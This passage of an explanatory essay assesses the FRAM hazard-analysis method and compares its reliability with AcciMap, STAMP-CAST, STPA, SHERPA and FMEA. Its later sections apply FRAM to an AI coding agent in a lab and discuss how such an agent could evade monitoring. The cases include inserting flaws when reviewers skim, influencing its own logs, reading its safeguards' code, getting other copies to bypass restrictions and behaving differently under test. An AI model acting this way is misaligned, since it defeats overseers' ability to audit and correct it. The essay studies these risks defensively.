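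Monte Carlo simulation can sample a model's joint states when there are too many to check individually. A computer randomly draws a state for each function, weighted by how often each state occurs, calculates the effect on the couplings, and repeats this many times. Patriarca, Di Gravio and Costantino (2017), in *A Monte Carlo evolution of the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM)*, introduced such a method to find critical functions and links, and illustrated it with aircraft or vehicles straying onto a runway. They used only timing and precision, which they say can describe most consequences.

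Sampling avoids having to list every joint state, which is impossible, and it can reveal coincidences that average scores hide. But somebody has to specify which variations tend to occur together. If the late alarm and the hurried inspection each happen on 20 percent of nights, independently, both will happen on 4 percent of nights. If the technician instead hurries on nine out of ten nights when the alarm is late, both will happen on 18 percent. An interviewer who asks only how often each one occurs will hear 20 percent in either case, so she also has to ask what the technician does when the alarm is late.

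Simulation can also miss rare combinations. One that occurs once in 10,000 nights has about a 10 percent chance of appearing in 1,000 simulated nights. In FRAMalyse, the user decides how many runs to make, how high a coupling's score must be to count as critical, and how often a path may exceed that level before the program marks it red. The frequencies come from interviews or measurements, so any errors in them carry over into the results.

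Scoring and sampling can still be useful. An analyst with 799 couplings needs a way to choose which to examine first, and a ranking that leads her to the alarm and the inspection helps if she then asks what happens when both vary. The danger is that she stops at the ranking because she mistakes a number for a finding. Managers encourage this because, as Grabbe and Du note, they tend to want numbers for their decisions.

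### Too big to draw, check or maintain

Software can mostly solve the problem of a model that is too big to draw. Grabbe and colleagues could not describe their whole model in a 44-page article, so they explained one part of it and published the rest as a file that anyone can open in the Visualiser. Other researchers could do the same, but when Luijcks and colleagues requested the full diagrams from six papers, they received only one. They suggest that a reader's ability to tell the links apart could be a sign of quality, because a diagram is supposed to help the people who do the work understand it. By that standard, a data file is enough for other analysts, but workers such as nurses and drivers still need a diagram they can read.

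Checking is harder because it takes the time of people who know the work. The seven experts met for nine and a half hours in all, which would have allowed 43 seconds for each of the 799 couplings if they had discussed nothing else. They also had to discuss the functions, and most sessions covered only part of the model. The later simulator experiment tested 43 predictions, all about the effects of just two functions.

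A large model can still be incomplete. The overtaking model has no function for paying attention, although inattention is a common factor in accidents. Grabbe and colleagues say that other functions include attention implicitly, so their analysis could not confirm its importance. A reviewer can notice such a gap more easily among 23 functions than among 285.

A limit on model size could therefore be based on checking time instead of a fixed number of functions. If a group of workers took ten minutes to check each coupling (an invented figure), they would need 80 minutes for the alarm model, about five and a half hours for a typical health-care diagram, and 133 hours for the overtaking model. A hospital might release staff for one working day, but not for the more than three weeks that the overtaking model would take. An analyst who expects to build a model that large could agree in advance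 which parts the workers will check, and mark the others as unchecked.

Updating the model takes more effort each time the work it describes changes. In the overtaking model each function has five or six couplings on average, so after a change to one function an analyst would start by checking those. But Grabbe and colleagues calculate each network measure relative to the total for all functions, so a new link shifts the weights everywhere and may change the ranking even among functions that nobody has touched. A computer can recalculate the weights quickly, but if the change also affects how people vary their work, somebody has to interview them again.

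## Are other hazard analysis methods more reliable?

A plant manager who distrusts FRAM still needs some method, so FRAM's weaknesses are a reason to choose another method only if that method does better. Researchers have tested several alternatives by asking analysts to repeat an analysis, comparing the results with an expert's, or both.

### How researchers score a method

To measure reliability, researchers train a group of analysts, have them analyse an accident or a system, and ask them to repeat the analysis some weeks later. They compare each analyst's two answers with each other, and sometimes with her colleagues' answers. To measure accuracy, they compare the analysts' answers with a reference analysis, usually done by experts. Both scores use hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections, as in the driving experiment.

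Suppose Ana sorts ten factors behind an accident into eight levels, from equipment up to government. Four weeks later she sorts them again, putting six on the same level as before and four on a different one. The six are hits. Each of the other four counts as both a false alarm, because she did not choose the earlier level again, and a miss, because her first answer did not predict the new level. Ten factors and eight levels make 80 possible placements, so the remaining 66 are correct rejections.

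| Measure | Calculation | Ana's score |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 6 ÷ (6 + 4) | 0.60 |
| False alarm rate | 4 ÷ (4 + 66) | 0.06 |
| Matthews correlation | (6 × 66 − 4 × 4) ÷ √(10 × 10 × 70 × 70) | 0.54 |

Almost any analyst would get an acceptable false alarm rate here. Even one who placed the factors at random would average 0.125, well below the 0.20 that researchers in this field accept. Her Matthews correlation would be about zero, so that measure and the hit rate are better for judging a method.

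### Three methods for analysing accidents

AcciMap, which grew out of Rasmussen's work, arranges the factors behind an accident by level and links them. Analysts use STAMP-CAST, which is based on Leveson's theory, to identify who controlled what, with what feedback, and where control or feedback failed. The newer AcciNet attaches factors to a network of the tasks involved.

Hulme, Stanton and colleagues (2021), in *Are accident analysis methods fit for purpose?*, compared trained practitioners' analyses using these three methods with an expert analysis. The methods achieved similar, moderate scores, which the researchers judged unsatisfactory.

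The same research programme then tested reliability in *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (2023). Thirty people who worked in safety or human factors attended two one-day workshops four weeks apart. They practised each method for half an hour on the capsizing of the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise. Then they worked alone for an hour per method on a 2018 collision in Arizona, in which an automated Uber car killed a pedestrian.

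The researchers made the task easier than a real investigation. They supplied the contributory factors (37 for AcciMap, 35 for AcciNet and 17 for STAMP-CAST) and a finished control structure and task network. Participants only had to place the factors and then link or classify them. The researchers compared all 30 participants' answers with their own earlier ones, but compared answers between participants for only ten of the more experienced people.

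| Method | Same analyst, four weeks apart: hit rate | Same analyst: Matthews correlation | Different analysts: hit rate | Different analysts: Matthews correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AcciMap | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| STAMP-CAST | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| AcciNet | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.34 |

The scores for the same analyst are averages, and those for different analysts are medians. No method reached the hit rate of 0.80 that the researchers had set as acceptable. Analysts repeated their own results about equally well with every method, but agreed with each other most when they used STAMP-CAST. The researchers suggest that its ready-made control structure and simple list of failures may explain the higher agreement.

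STAMP-CAST's lead is large, but the evidence for it is weaker than the 90 comparisons per method suggest. Ten people form only 45 pairs, and the researchers scored each pair in both directions. Reversing a pair swaps misses and false alarms, which leaves the Matthews correlation unchanged, so half the values are duplicates. All the values come from the same ten people and one accident.

The result most relevant to FRAM concerns AcciMap's links, the nearest equivalent to couplings. Analysts were fairly consistent when they placed factors on levels, with an average hit rate of 0.76 against their own earlier answers. The average was only 0.36 when they drew links between the factors, meaning that about a third of the links an analyst drew at the second workshop were ones she had drawn at the first. Between different analysts, the median hit rate for links was 0.27.

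A FRAM analyst would have more help, because workers can tell her what depends on what and the software shows her which aspects are still unconnected. But she would have to find the functions herself, which these participants did not have to do.

Analysts using other methods have also disagreed over links and causal factors. Igene, Johnson and Long asked three teams to analyse a health-care case with AcciMap. The teams drew 15, 31 and 21 links, according to *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods*. In *Four studies, two methods, one accident*, Jun, Waterson and Filho (2018) compared four independent analyses of the Sewol ferry disaster in South Korea. The causal factors overlapped by 65 percent among analysts using STAMP, the theory behind STAMP-CAST, and by 38 percent among those using AcciMap. Jun and colleagues conclude that a more structured method can make the results more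 reliable.

Inexperience may explain some of the disagreement in the workshops. Only eight of the 30 participants rated their expertise in AcciMap as medium or high, and only two did so for STAMP-CAST. *Toward the translation of systems thinking methods in patient safety practice* (Salmon, King and colleagues) calls for more training and for changes that make such methods easier to use. Training can take far longer than a workshop. *Evaluating the use of systems thinking methods in healthcare* (King, Read and colleagues, 2025) followed 67 Australian health-care workers for six months as they learned AcciMap and Net-HARMS, a method for assessing future risk.

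### What the expert answer rests on

An accuracy score depends on the expert's answer being right. For an accident, nobody has a complete list of the true causes, so the reference analysis is a judgement. A participant who agrees with it gets a high score even if both are wrong.

If researchers used Ana's analysis of the alarm plant as the expert answer and scored Ben's against it, he would score no hits. Ana identified the hurried inspection and Ben the late alarm, so his finding would count as a false positive, even though it was correct, and hers would count as one he missed. Ana would also score no hits if Ben's analysis were the expert answer.

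Something similar happened in a test of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System (Net-HARMS), which is used to identify risks in individual tasks and in the way tasks interact. Dallat and Salmon's *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System* found that individual participants did poorly. Subject matter experts then reviewed the participants' false alarms and thought these might be credible risks. Some of the apparent error may therefore have come from gaps in the reference used to score the participants.

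The participants did much better once the researchers pooled their analyses. Pooling can help even when each analyst finds risks at random. If each finds four of the ten risks on the expert list, and chance decides which four, three analysts together will find nearly eight on average. But if each also lists three risks that are not on it, the pool may contain nine entries scored as false alarms. *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* warns against pooling unreliable analyses for this reason. The score can't show whether the extra entries are noise or risks that the experts overlooked, so somebody has to check.

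### STPA, and the one benchmark that included FRAM

Investigators use AcciMap, STAMP-CAST and AcciNet after an accident. For future risk, the main alternative to FRAM is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which, like STAMP-CAST, comes from Leveson's theory. An STPA analyst draws a control structure, showing who or what controls each process, and then asks how each control action could be unsafe, for example by coming too late or not at all. Users of Event Analysis of Systemic Teamwork Broken Links (EAST-BL) start with networks of tasks, people and information, and ask what would happen if a link broke.

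In *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods in Human Factors*, Hulme, Stanton and colleagues (2022) tested STPA, EAST-BL and Net-HARMS with three groups of participants, who applied the methods on two occasions. Reliability and accuracy were weak to moderate, and the differences between the methods were not statistically significant. Participants identified the most risks with STPA, but this does not necessarily mean that their results were more accurate.

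A smaller test did include FRAM. In *Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks*, McCormack, Read and colleagues (2023) gave four analysts one method each: Net-HARMS, EAST-BL, FRAM or STPA. The analysts all assessed the same hypothetical workplace, and the researchers compared their results with a benchmark analysis. STPA had the highest hit rate and Matthews correlation, and the second lowest false alarm rate. The researchers recommend it for assessing hazardous manual tasks.

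FRAM scored lower than STPA against a benchmark, but each method had only one analyst, so it is unclear whether the method or the analyst made the difference. If all four methods and all four analysts were equally good, FRAM would still have had a three-in-four chance of not finishing first. In a larger test, Hulme and colleagues found no clear winner among the three other methods, which is a reason to be cautious about a ranking based on four analysts.

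The comparison may also suit some methods better than others. An STPA analyst produces a list of unsafe control actions, which a researcher can match fairly directly against a list of risks. A FRAM analyst may report that a late alarm and a skipped test together delay the valve. If the benchmark lists risks one at a time, the researcher has to decide whether to count this as one hit, two hits or a false positive.

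FRAM still has no reliability score. A manager should therefore be more uncertain about FRAM than about STAMP-CAST, but the missing score is no reason to conclude that FRAM is worse. Analysts agreed more when a method gave them more structure, and FRAM gives them little, so she might expect two FRAM analysts to agree less than two STAMP-CAST analysts. But a test could prove her wrong, and the methods that researchers have tested were not very reliable.

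The driving experiment does not fill the gap either. Its Matthews correlations were close to zero, against 0.3 to 0.5 in the workshops, but the two sets of numbers measure different things. Grabbe and colleagues compared a model with what drivers did, while the workshop researchers compared analysts with themselves, with one another or with an expert. An AcciMap analyst could agree perfectly with an expert and still be unable to predict collisions.

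### Two hospital teams and seven risk assessors

Older methods that produce numbers have had the same trouble. One is failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), an engineering method that hospitals have used since the early 1990s. A team maps a process, lists the ways each step could fail, and scores each failure for severity, probability and how hard it is to detect. It then multiplies the three scores to get a risk priority number.

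Two teams from the same British hospital trust, each with members from several professions, separately analysed how staff use the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. Both divided the process into five main steps, but they identified different failures and gave very different risk priority numbers.

Multiplying ratings makes disagreements about them look larger. Suppose one team scores a failure 8 for severity, 4 for probability and 5 for detection, which gives 160. Another team scores it 7, 3 and 4, which gives 84. The teams differ by only one point on each scale, but the second total is little more than half the first. If the hospital acts only on failures that score above 100, it would act on this one using the first team's ratings but not the second's.

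In *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012) also examined whether the two teams' results were valid. They compared the process maps with what they saw on the wards, showed the findings to other health-care professionals, and checked them against the trust's database of reported incidents. The study cast doubt on FMEA's validity as well as its reliability. Such checks depend less on one expert's opinion, though an incident database contains only incidents that have already happened and that staff chose to report.

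Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014) note in *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* that researchers had found low reliability in some of the other methods hospitals use to anticipate hazards, as well as in FMEA.

Quantitative risk assessment, in which engineers estimate how often each accident would occur and how much harm it would do, is common in the chemical industry. Around 2000, a European project called ASSURANCE had seven teams separately assess the same ammonia storage facility. They gave widely different frequencies for the same accidents, although they largely agreed on which would be the worst. Engineers therefore still rely on judgement when they use equations and failure data. FRAM users avoid this error only because they do not estimate frequencies.

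### SHERPA and FRAM on the same patients

The most direct comparison of FRAM with an older method is *What kinds of insights do Safety-I and Safety-II approaches provide?* (Sujan, Lounsbury and colleagues, 2024), which applied both FRAM and SHERPA to the care of patients whose condition worsens after surgery. SHERPA, the Systematic Human Error Reduction and Prediction Approach, was developed in the nuclear industry in the 1980s.

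A SHERPA analyst breaks a job into steps and classifies each as action, checking, retrieving information, communication or selection. Each type has its own list of errors, such as "check omitted" or "action mistimed", and there are 24 across the five types. For each plausible error, the analyst records the consequences, the conditions that make it more likely and possible remedies. She looks first for remedies that rely less on people, then for ways to make the right action easier.

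Sujan and colleagues compared how SHERPA and FRAM represent clinical work, how an analyst assesses it, and what kind of recommendations follow. An analyst using SHERPA focuses on errors and their controls, while one using FRAM focuses on dependencies and the ways staff adapt. The researchers regard the methods as complementary, since a hospital can try to remove errors and also support whatever makes care go well.

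The alarm plant makes the difference concrete. The table sets out what an analyst would be likely to find there with each method.

| What happened | With SHERPA | With FRAM |
|---|---|---|
| The technician skipped the handwheel test | Found, because "check omitted" is on the list | Found if somebody mentions it |
| She did not report the stiff wheel | Found, as incomplete communication | Found, as an imprecise Output |
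| The alarm came three minutes late | Missed, because a device raises it and the list covers human errors | Found if the analyst questions the default that machines are stable |
| The late alarm made her hurry | Partly found, as time pressure on the inspection | Found, through the couplings |
| The delay and the skipped test together opened the vent | Missed, because the analyst takes the steps one at a time | Found if she examines a night with both |

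SHERPA's advantage is that its list makes the analyst consider errors nobody has thought to ask about. With SHERPA, Ben would have had to consider a skipped handwheel test even though nobody had mentioned one to him. The disadvantage is that the list also covers every other check in the plant that somebody might skip, including many that nobody ever skips. FRAM's advantage is in the last two rows, and it depends on the analyst having the right information and choosing the right night.

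The hospital comparison cannot show which method is more reliable. One researcher, experienced in both methods, did both analyses, and Sujan and colleagues describe the exercise as critical reflection rather than an independent evaluation. What the researcher learned with one method could easily influence the other analysis. McCormack's group avoided that problem by using a different analyst for each method, but could not then separate the effect of the analyst from that of the method. According to guidance from the University of York on autonomous systems in health care, it is impossible to compare methods without some kind of confounding.

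According to Sujan and colleagues, several studies have found that SHERPA has good reliability and validity. This is the strongest evidence in the field that another method does better than FRAM could claim to do. However, SHERPA has a narrower task, and two people can more easily agree on whether a nurse might skip a check than on how a whole ward's adjustments combine.

### Which weaknesses belong to FRAM

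The results of all these methods depend on the analyst. In the workshops, people using the same factors and the same ready-made model still disagreed with each other, and with their own earlier judgments a month later. This weakness is probably greater in FRAM than in SHERPA or STAMP-CAST because FRAM leaves more decisions open, but no one has measured how much greater.

Other methods are weakly validated too. Hulme's group found none of the accident analysis methods satisfactory, and FMEA did badly in tests after decades of use. FRAM has the particular difficulties that findings about combinations are harder to score and that a missing reaction does not refute a coupling. With STPA, researchers can at least count how many of an expert's risks the analyst found.

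The lack of stopping rules is partly specific to FRAM. Every analyst has to decide where the system ends, and a SHERPA analyst who leaves a step out of her task breakdown will never consider errors in it. But once she has listed the steps, she is finished when she has gone through the list of errors for each, and an STPA analyst is finished when she has asked the same questions about every control action. They then know they have completed the method, though not whether they have found every hazard, as the late alarm shows. A FRAM analyst has no list of situations to work through, so she can't be sure even that she has completed the method. Sujan and colleagues, who use FRAM themselves, wrote in their 2022 review of its use in hospitals that gaps in the guidance can lead to misuse and disappointing results.

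We can learn little about scale from the tests, since participants had an hour per method and a prepared list of factors. As a system grows, FRAM should become harder to use more quickly than SHERPA, because its users look at combinations of functions. If each of the 210 foreground functions in the overtaking model were one SHERPA step, an analyst would have at most nine errors to consider for each, or 1,890 altogether. She could finish that in weeks, but nobody could go through all the joint states of the same functions. SHERPA's users do not look at combinations, which keeps the work manageable but means they would have missed what scalded the operator.

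## Does FRAM work on a component nobody can see inside?

People can observe what an opaque component does but cannot derive it from a readable specification. The usual example is a large learned program. FRAM looks well suited to opaque components because the analyst never has to say how a function works, and needs to know only what the component supplies, what it depends on and how its Output varies. A fault tree requires a list of the ways each part can fail, and nobody has a full list for a program that learned its behaviour from data. Slater (2025), in *What is a Function in FRAM?*, credits Hollnagel with modelling systems as functions, "not detailed physical components".

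Hollnagel also had poorly understood systems in mind from early on. In *From FRAM (Functional Resonance Accident Model) to FRAM (Functional Resonance Analysis Method)* (2008), he calls a system intractable if people know its principles of functioning only partly or not at all, and if describing it takes a long time and many details. He places FRAM among the methods for such systems.

STPA requires analysts to describe more than FRAM does, including how each controller makes decisions and its internal picture of the process it controls, which is hard to do for a learned program. In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) applied STPA to a linear regression that warns of sepsis in premature babies, a program that learns to dose insulin, and generators that turn text into images for storyboards. They found that the steps of STPA still apply, but analysts have to adapt them to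 opacity, autonomy and complex outputs. The adaptation differs between systems because a linear regression, unlike an image generator, is a formula that people can read.

FRAM users have always studied people, and nobody can see inside a person. An analyst cannot inspect the technician's reasoning when she skips the handwheel test, but can ask her why. The technician can explain that the other unit was calling, and a colleague can confirm it. Analysts get most of their information for FRAM this way. ICAO lists the need for detailed system information before the analysis among the method's limitations, and for an opaque program that information has to come from a source other than interviews.

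### A learned alarm

Suppose the alarm plant replaces its fixed threshold with the learned classifier. The diagram still applies, as before, but the entry for variability now has to come from measurement. The instrument engineer could read the old rule, which waited for several high readings in a row, and work out that jumpy readings would delay the alarm. She can't read the classifier that way, so the analyst has to run it on recorded readings and count the results. As an invented example, say the plant has records of 200 occasions when the pressure crossed the limit, none of them used to train the classifier.

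| Alarm sounds | Occasions | Timing in FRAM |
|---|---|---|
| After 2 minutes | 188 | On time |
| After 5 minutes | 10 | Too late |
| Never | 2 | Not at all |

An analyst who kept FRAM's default would have written "on time". Hollnagel's handbook lets her depart from that default, because it assumes machines are stable "unless there is reason to believe otherwise". He names technology whose inner workings nobody really understands as a source of variability, and says this is clearly the case for software. But he also assumes that a machine's potential variability stays dormant while operating conditions are normal. The classifier violates that assumption, since its ten late alarms came on ordinary nights with readings well inside the instrument's range.

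The table contains estimates. Two missed alarms in 200 are compatible with a true miss rate between about 0.1 and 3.6 percent. Even if the classifier had missed none, the true rate could be as high as 1.5 percent. The 200 occasions also come from the plant as it was, so they are weak evidence of how the classifier would perform with a new liquid or a new pump.

From measurement, the analyst learns how often the alarm is late but not why. With the old rule, she knew that jumpy readings caused the delay, so she could ask on which nights the readings jump. Now she has ten late alarms and does not know what they have in common. She could search the plant's records for a shared factor, such as the outside temperature or the shift, but if she tried 20 unrelated factors, about one would pass the usual 5 percent test by chance. The technician is also worse off. Hollnagel argues that approximate adjustments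 usually work partly because people know what to expect and compensate, and the technician no longer knows when to expect a late alarm.

It matters why the classifier is late, because a late alarm is dangerous only when it coincides with a hurried inspection. Few late alarms will do so if they occur at random, but most will if the classifier is late whenever the feed to the vessel changes often and those are also the busy nights.

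### An AI coding agent in a laboratory

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (June 2026), Aurelio Carlucci, Sean Fillingham, James Walpole and Jakub Kryś applied FRAM to a much larger opaque component. Their case was a company that develops the most advanced AI models and lets its staff use an AI coding agent, a program that writes and runs code with some independence. They studied the risk of loss of control, which they define as a state in which people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm. They also applied STPA and a related method for finding gaps in published plans.

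The researchers based their generic company on public documents, mainly from Anthropic and OpenAI, and assumed it had reasonable safeguards, such as restricted access, automated monitoring and human review. Their FRAM model has six functions.

| Function | Performed by | Outputs |
|---|---|---|
| F1: to develop software using an AI agent | Developer | Task prompt, approvals during the work, pull request |
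| F2: to generate and execute code changes | The agent and the software that runs it | Code with a written rationale, session logs |
| F3: to integrate changes into the codebase | Automated tests, human reviewer, release software | Updated codebase, deployed code |
| F4: to monitor and oversee agent activity | Automated monitor, human analysts | Risk score |
| B1: to provide development infrastructure and compute | Platform engineers | Computing budget, file and network access, logging equipment |
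| B2: to set and maintain policies, permissions and constraints | Safety team, leadership, security staff | System prompt, permissions, review requirements, alert thresholds, escalation criteria, coding standards, security training |

A pull request is a proposed change that others check before it is added to the shared code, and a system prompt is a standing instruction to the agent. F1 to F4 are foreground functions, and B1 and B2 are background functions.

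Carlucci and colleagues had to override FRAM's default assumptions about technology. In their account, the agent's output varies as often and as widely as a person's and depends as much on context. But the agent works at machine speed and lacks the social accountability that restrains people. Its code ranges from correct to subtly wrong, with security flaws that look like sensible design choices. The researchers suggest that FRAM may need a formal extension for functions that are neither technological nor human in the usual sense.

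That last kind of flaw also fits FRAM's precision scale badly. Hollnagel describes an imprecise Output as one that the next function has to spend time interpreting or verifying before using it. Code with a hidden flaw looks precise, so the reviewer spends no extra time on it.

The list of aspects gives 18 couplings, none of them loose, so the software would mark nothing in red. But on the software's default settings, the model would stall immediately. The developer's function waits for code from the agent, while the agent's function waits for a task prompt from the developer. Integration waits for the monitor's risk score, while the monitor waits for deployed code. An analyst can easily repair both deadlocks, but to repair the second she must find out whether a change may go in before the score arrives. According to the public sources, it may. Both Anthropic and OpenAI describe monitoring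 that takes place after a session ends, and OpenAI gives a delay of 30 minutes. A reviewer who approves a change ten minutes into that delay therefore decides 20 minutes before the score is available.

The researchers then asked what would happen if several functions were merely acceptable at the same time, and derived four resonance patterns:

- Correlated control drift: over months, permission exceptions accumulate and staff delete monitoring rules that have never caught anything. Review requirements stay the same while the number of pull requests grows, and nobody updates the system prompt after a model upgrade. Each decision is reasonable, but all of them respond to the same pressures and weaken the safeguards together.
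- Model swap discontinuity: the company replaces the AI model overnight, but the monitoring is still calibrated to the old one.
- Codebase saturation: the agent's code becomes part of the codebase, which the agent reads before its next task. Tests and documentation come to reflect its judgement, including any systematic biases that the tests ought to catch.
- Rationale-anchored review: the reviewer reads the agent's explanation before or alongside the code, and ends up confirming the stated intention instead of judging the code independently.

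The researchers also reported two patterns they had discarded, to show readers where the method had yielded nothing useful. The first, decay of the control infrastructure, turned out to be a matter of ordinary software quality management. In the second, information left the company through side effects of the agent's work, which the researchers judged unrealistic given the safeguards they had assumed. The decision to discard the second pattern is less well supported, because the public documents describing those safeguards also record agents getting around some of them.

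Only some of the four patterns are resonance in Hollnagel's sense. Control drift comes closest, since several safeguards loosen at once and each change would be tolerable alone. Rationale-anchored review requires no such coincidence. The researchers say that even a careful reviewer is anchored, so the effect is present on any ordinary day, and an analyst could find it by asking what the reviewer reads first. The diagram makes the effect harder to see because no line joins the agent to the reviewer. The rationale goes from the agent to the developer, who passes it on as part of "PR submitted".

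FRAM also overlaps with STPA here. The researchers' STPA list already includes excessive trust after good past performance, thresholds that relax after repeated false alarms, and warnings buried under routine data. FRAM adds that one function, B2, sets the terms for all four foreground functions, so the safeguards can weaken together. This is a useful finding about the company, and it does not require seeing inside the agent. The researchers are right that their methods found risks that tests of the AI model alone would miss, but that does not show that FRAM was necessary.

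The researchers acknowledge that FRAM is meant for work-as-done and that they had only public descriptions, which are mostly work-as-imagined. These included a few details of actual practice, such as a source saying that developers often approve some of the agent's changes automatically. Because a language model helped identify couplings and suggested patterns, the researchers present the patterns as candidates rather than a complete list. They expect other analysts with the same sources to produce different models. They did not rank the patterns, because nobody outside such a company has the data to say how often any of them occurs.

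### A stable policy that drifts

The researchers treat B2 as background because policies are stable during a single coding task, but their first pattern depends on those policies drifting over weeks and months. They noticed the conflict and explain in an appendix note that they promote B2 to the foreground for that pattern.

Promoting B2 to a foreground function has no effect on the model. A foreground function needs at least one Input, and B2 has only Outputs, so the software would still class it as a background function. Those Outputs account for 7 of the 18 couplings, so the model shows what a weaker policy would affect, but not what weakens the policy.

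The description of the pattern already lists productivity, alert fatigue and trust as causes, and an analyst could turn these into couplings. The people who set policy hear complaints from developers about blocked actions, from monitoring staff about too many false alarms, and from reviewers about a backlog. The drift then appears as a loop. Staff remove a rule because it never fires, fewer alerts follow, and the quiet looks like evidence that the rule was unnecessary. The analyst can then ask what would counteract the drift, perhaps a regular audit, and whether anyone is responsible for that work.

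Hollnagel's handbook covers a nearly identical case. An instruction is stable during a task, but an analyst interested in a longer period should study the writing and maintenance of instructions as a function. On that advice, the company needs one FRAM model for a coding task and another for a year of policy-making. The researchers' boundary suits the coding-task model, but the pattern belongs in the policy-making model.

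In half of the drift pattern, B2 does not vary. The review requirements stay the same while the pull requests multiply, and the system prompt stays the same after an upgrade. FRAM can describe this, because precision depends on what the next function needs. Rules may be precise for a reviewer who checks ten changes a day but imprecise when he checks fifty. Under the stopping rule, however, an analyst stops at functions that will not vary, and here the policy causes trouble by not varying. A better question for a background function is whether its Output will still be good enough when something else changes. In the model swap, the AI model changes, and none of the six functions supplies it.

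### Behaviour under observation and undrawn links

FRAM users assume that people try to do their work well. Hollnagel writes that people act to achieve an acceptable result, and he defines functional resonance as an unintended interaction. Carlucci and colleagues recognise that an agent that adapted its behaviour to evade monitoring would violate this assumption. None of their patterns requires such an agent, but the limit matters because deliberate evasion is one of the main worries about advanced AI.

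Strategic behaviour changes which variations occur together. Suppose one pull request in a hundred contains a serious flaw and the reviewer skims one in ten. If the two are unrelated, one pull request in a thousand will be both flawed and skimmed. If the agent could tell when the reviewer was going to skim, and introduced its flaws only then, ten in a thousand would be both. The overall rates of flaws and skimming would stay the same, so the ratings in the FRAM model would not change.

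An analyst could still use the FRAM diagram to think about sabotage by asking, for each coupling, what somebody could achieve by varying it on purpose, but that would be a different kind of analysis. STPA users have less to change, because they ask how a control action could be unsafe whatever the motive. The researchers' STPA list includes fabricated feedback and a last-moment evasive action by a program about to be shut down.

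A component can behave differently under observation even without a motive. If the plant tests its classifier with simulated pressure curves that are smoother than real ones, the classifier may respond on time in every drill but late in real use. The analyst's figures would then describe only the drills. People also work differently when observed, and FRAM users deal with this by asking colleagues, visiting often and checking records that weren't made for the analyst.

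For the coding agent, the records are the session logs. In the six-function model, those logs are an Output of F2, the function that the monitor is supposed to check. F2 combines the agent with the software that runs it. The monitor has independent evidence if the software writes the logs and the agent cannot influence them, but much weaker evidence if it can. The diagram is the same in both cases. An analyst who split F2 into "to write code" and "to record the session" would have to find out whether the agent can influence the logs.

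The agent may also know more about the monitor than the diagram suggests. The diagram has no coupling from F4 back to F2, so it doesn't show the agent learning how the company watches it. But the agent reads the codebase, and OpenAI has said that its internal agents can inspect the documentation and code of their own safeguards. The agent can therefore learn about the monitor through the coupling called "Codebase".

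Other links may be missing from the model entirely. Hollnagel held that nobody can know all the couplings in a system whose parts adapt to conditions, and the software's red rings cannot reveal the missing ones. Suppose the plant's classifier was trained on records that had the time printed beside each reading, and trouble happened to come mostly before the morning handover. The classifier may have learned to score the same readings higher at five in the morning than at noon. The time of day would then affect the alarm, and an engineer would probably not think to list it. The analyst could find the link by giving the classifier identical readings with different times.

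Links between agents are harder to represent. In the model, a single function, F2, represents every copy of the agent at work in the company. If one copy sends a message to another, F2 is supplying itself, and the FRAM Model Interpreter does not accept a function that feeds its Output directly back to itself. The analyst would need at least two agent functions to show the message. She would have reason to draw them even if nothing had gone wrong, because agents in some research set-ups share code and findings by design. According to Carlucci and colleagues, OpenAI has also flagged internal agents that called other copies of themselves to get around restrictions.

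A FRAM model is thus a poor guide to what an agent cannot do. An analyst can use it to argue that a path exists and should have a safeguard, but a missing line does not show that two functions are separate unless someone has tested the separation.

### How opacity affects each criticism

Opacity makes it harder to know when a FRAM model is finished. The analyst has to stop at the classifier's function because she cannot see inside it to divide it further. Yet Hollnagel advises breaking down functions that vary significantly, and the classifier may vary more than anything else in the plant. The hardest part is choosing instantiations, because an analyst who does not know what makes an alarm late does not know which nights to examine.

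The effect on subjectivity depends on whether anybody can measure the component. If Ana and Ben, the analysts who reached different conclusions about the plant, each ran the classifier on the same 200 records, both would find that it was late ten times, and it would no longer matter that only Ben had met the engineer. They might still disagree about whether five minutes counts as too late, but a manager could see that disagreement and settle it.

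Outsiders who study a company's coding agent have no such records, so they have to assume how it varies. Carlucci's group assumed that it varies like a person. Analysts who kept FRAM's default would have rated its code precise every time, leaving the reviewers and monitors with nothing to catch. The analyst therefore has more influence on the result when the agent is opaque. Using a language model to suggest couplings may hide this influence, since two teams that consult the same model could agree because both miss the couplings it omits.

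Validation is easier in one respect, because an opaque program can be run repeatedly. Grabbe's group could not change one of a driver's judgements while holding the rest constant, but the plant can run its classifier on the same readings a thousand times, change one reading, and see what happens to the alarm. This tests the coupling between the reading and the alarm far more cleanly than the driving experiment could test any coupling. Testing how the technician reacts still requires drills.

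This advantage shrinks if the agent may recognise a test, because its good results may hold only for tests. Researchers can avoid part of the problem by testing the people instead. If rationale-anchored review occurs, reviewers who see the agent's explanation should miss more flaws than reviewers who see only the code. A company could plant known flaws in a set of pull requests, show the explanations to half of its reviewers, and compare how many flaws each half finds. The agent need not take part, and the results could contradict the prediction. Researchers could also check for control drift by seeing whether permission exceptions, alert thresholds and review times loosen over the same months. Only the company has those figures, and the details could help an attacker, so Carlucci and colleagues suggest that it publish summaries and give an auditor the full data in confidence.

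Opacity has no direct effect on scale. A classifier with a million internal settings takes up one hexagon, as the fixed threshold did, and the number of functions depends on how people divide the work around it. Carlucci's group kept to six functions because they thought a full model of the monitoring, testing and access controls would be too dense for their purpose. The result was easy for them to read, but merging the agent with its logging software and drawing all its copies as one function hid who writes the logs and whether the copies can communicate, and saved perhaps two hexagons.

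## Can a FRAM model keep up with a component that keeps changing?

Suppose the supplier replaces the alarm plant's learned classifier with a newer version. The analyst measured the old version, so she has to find out how much of her FRAM model still holds.

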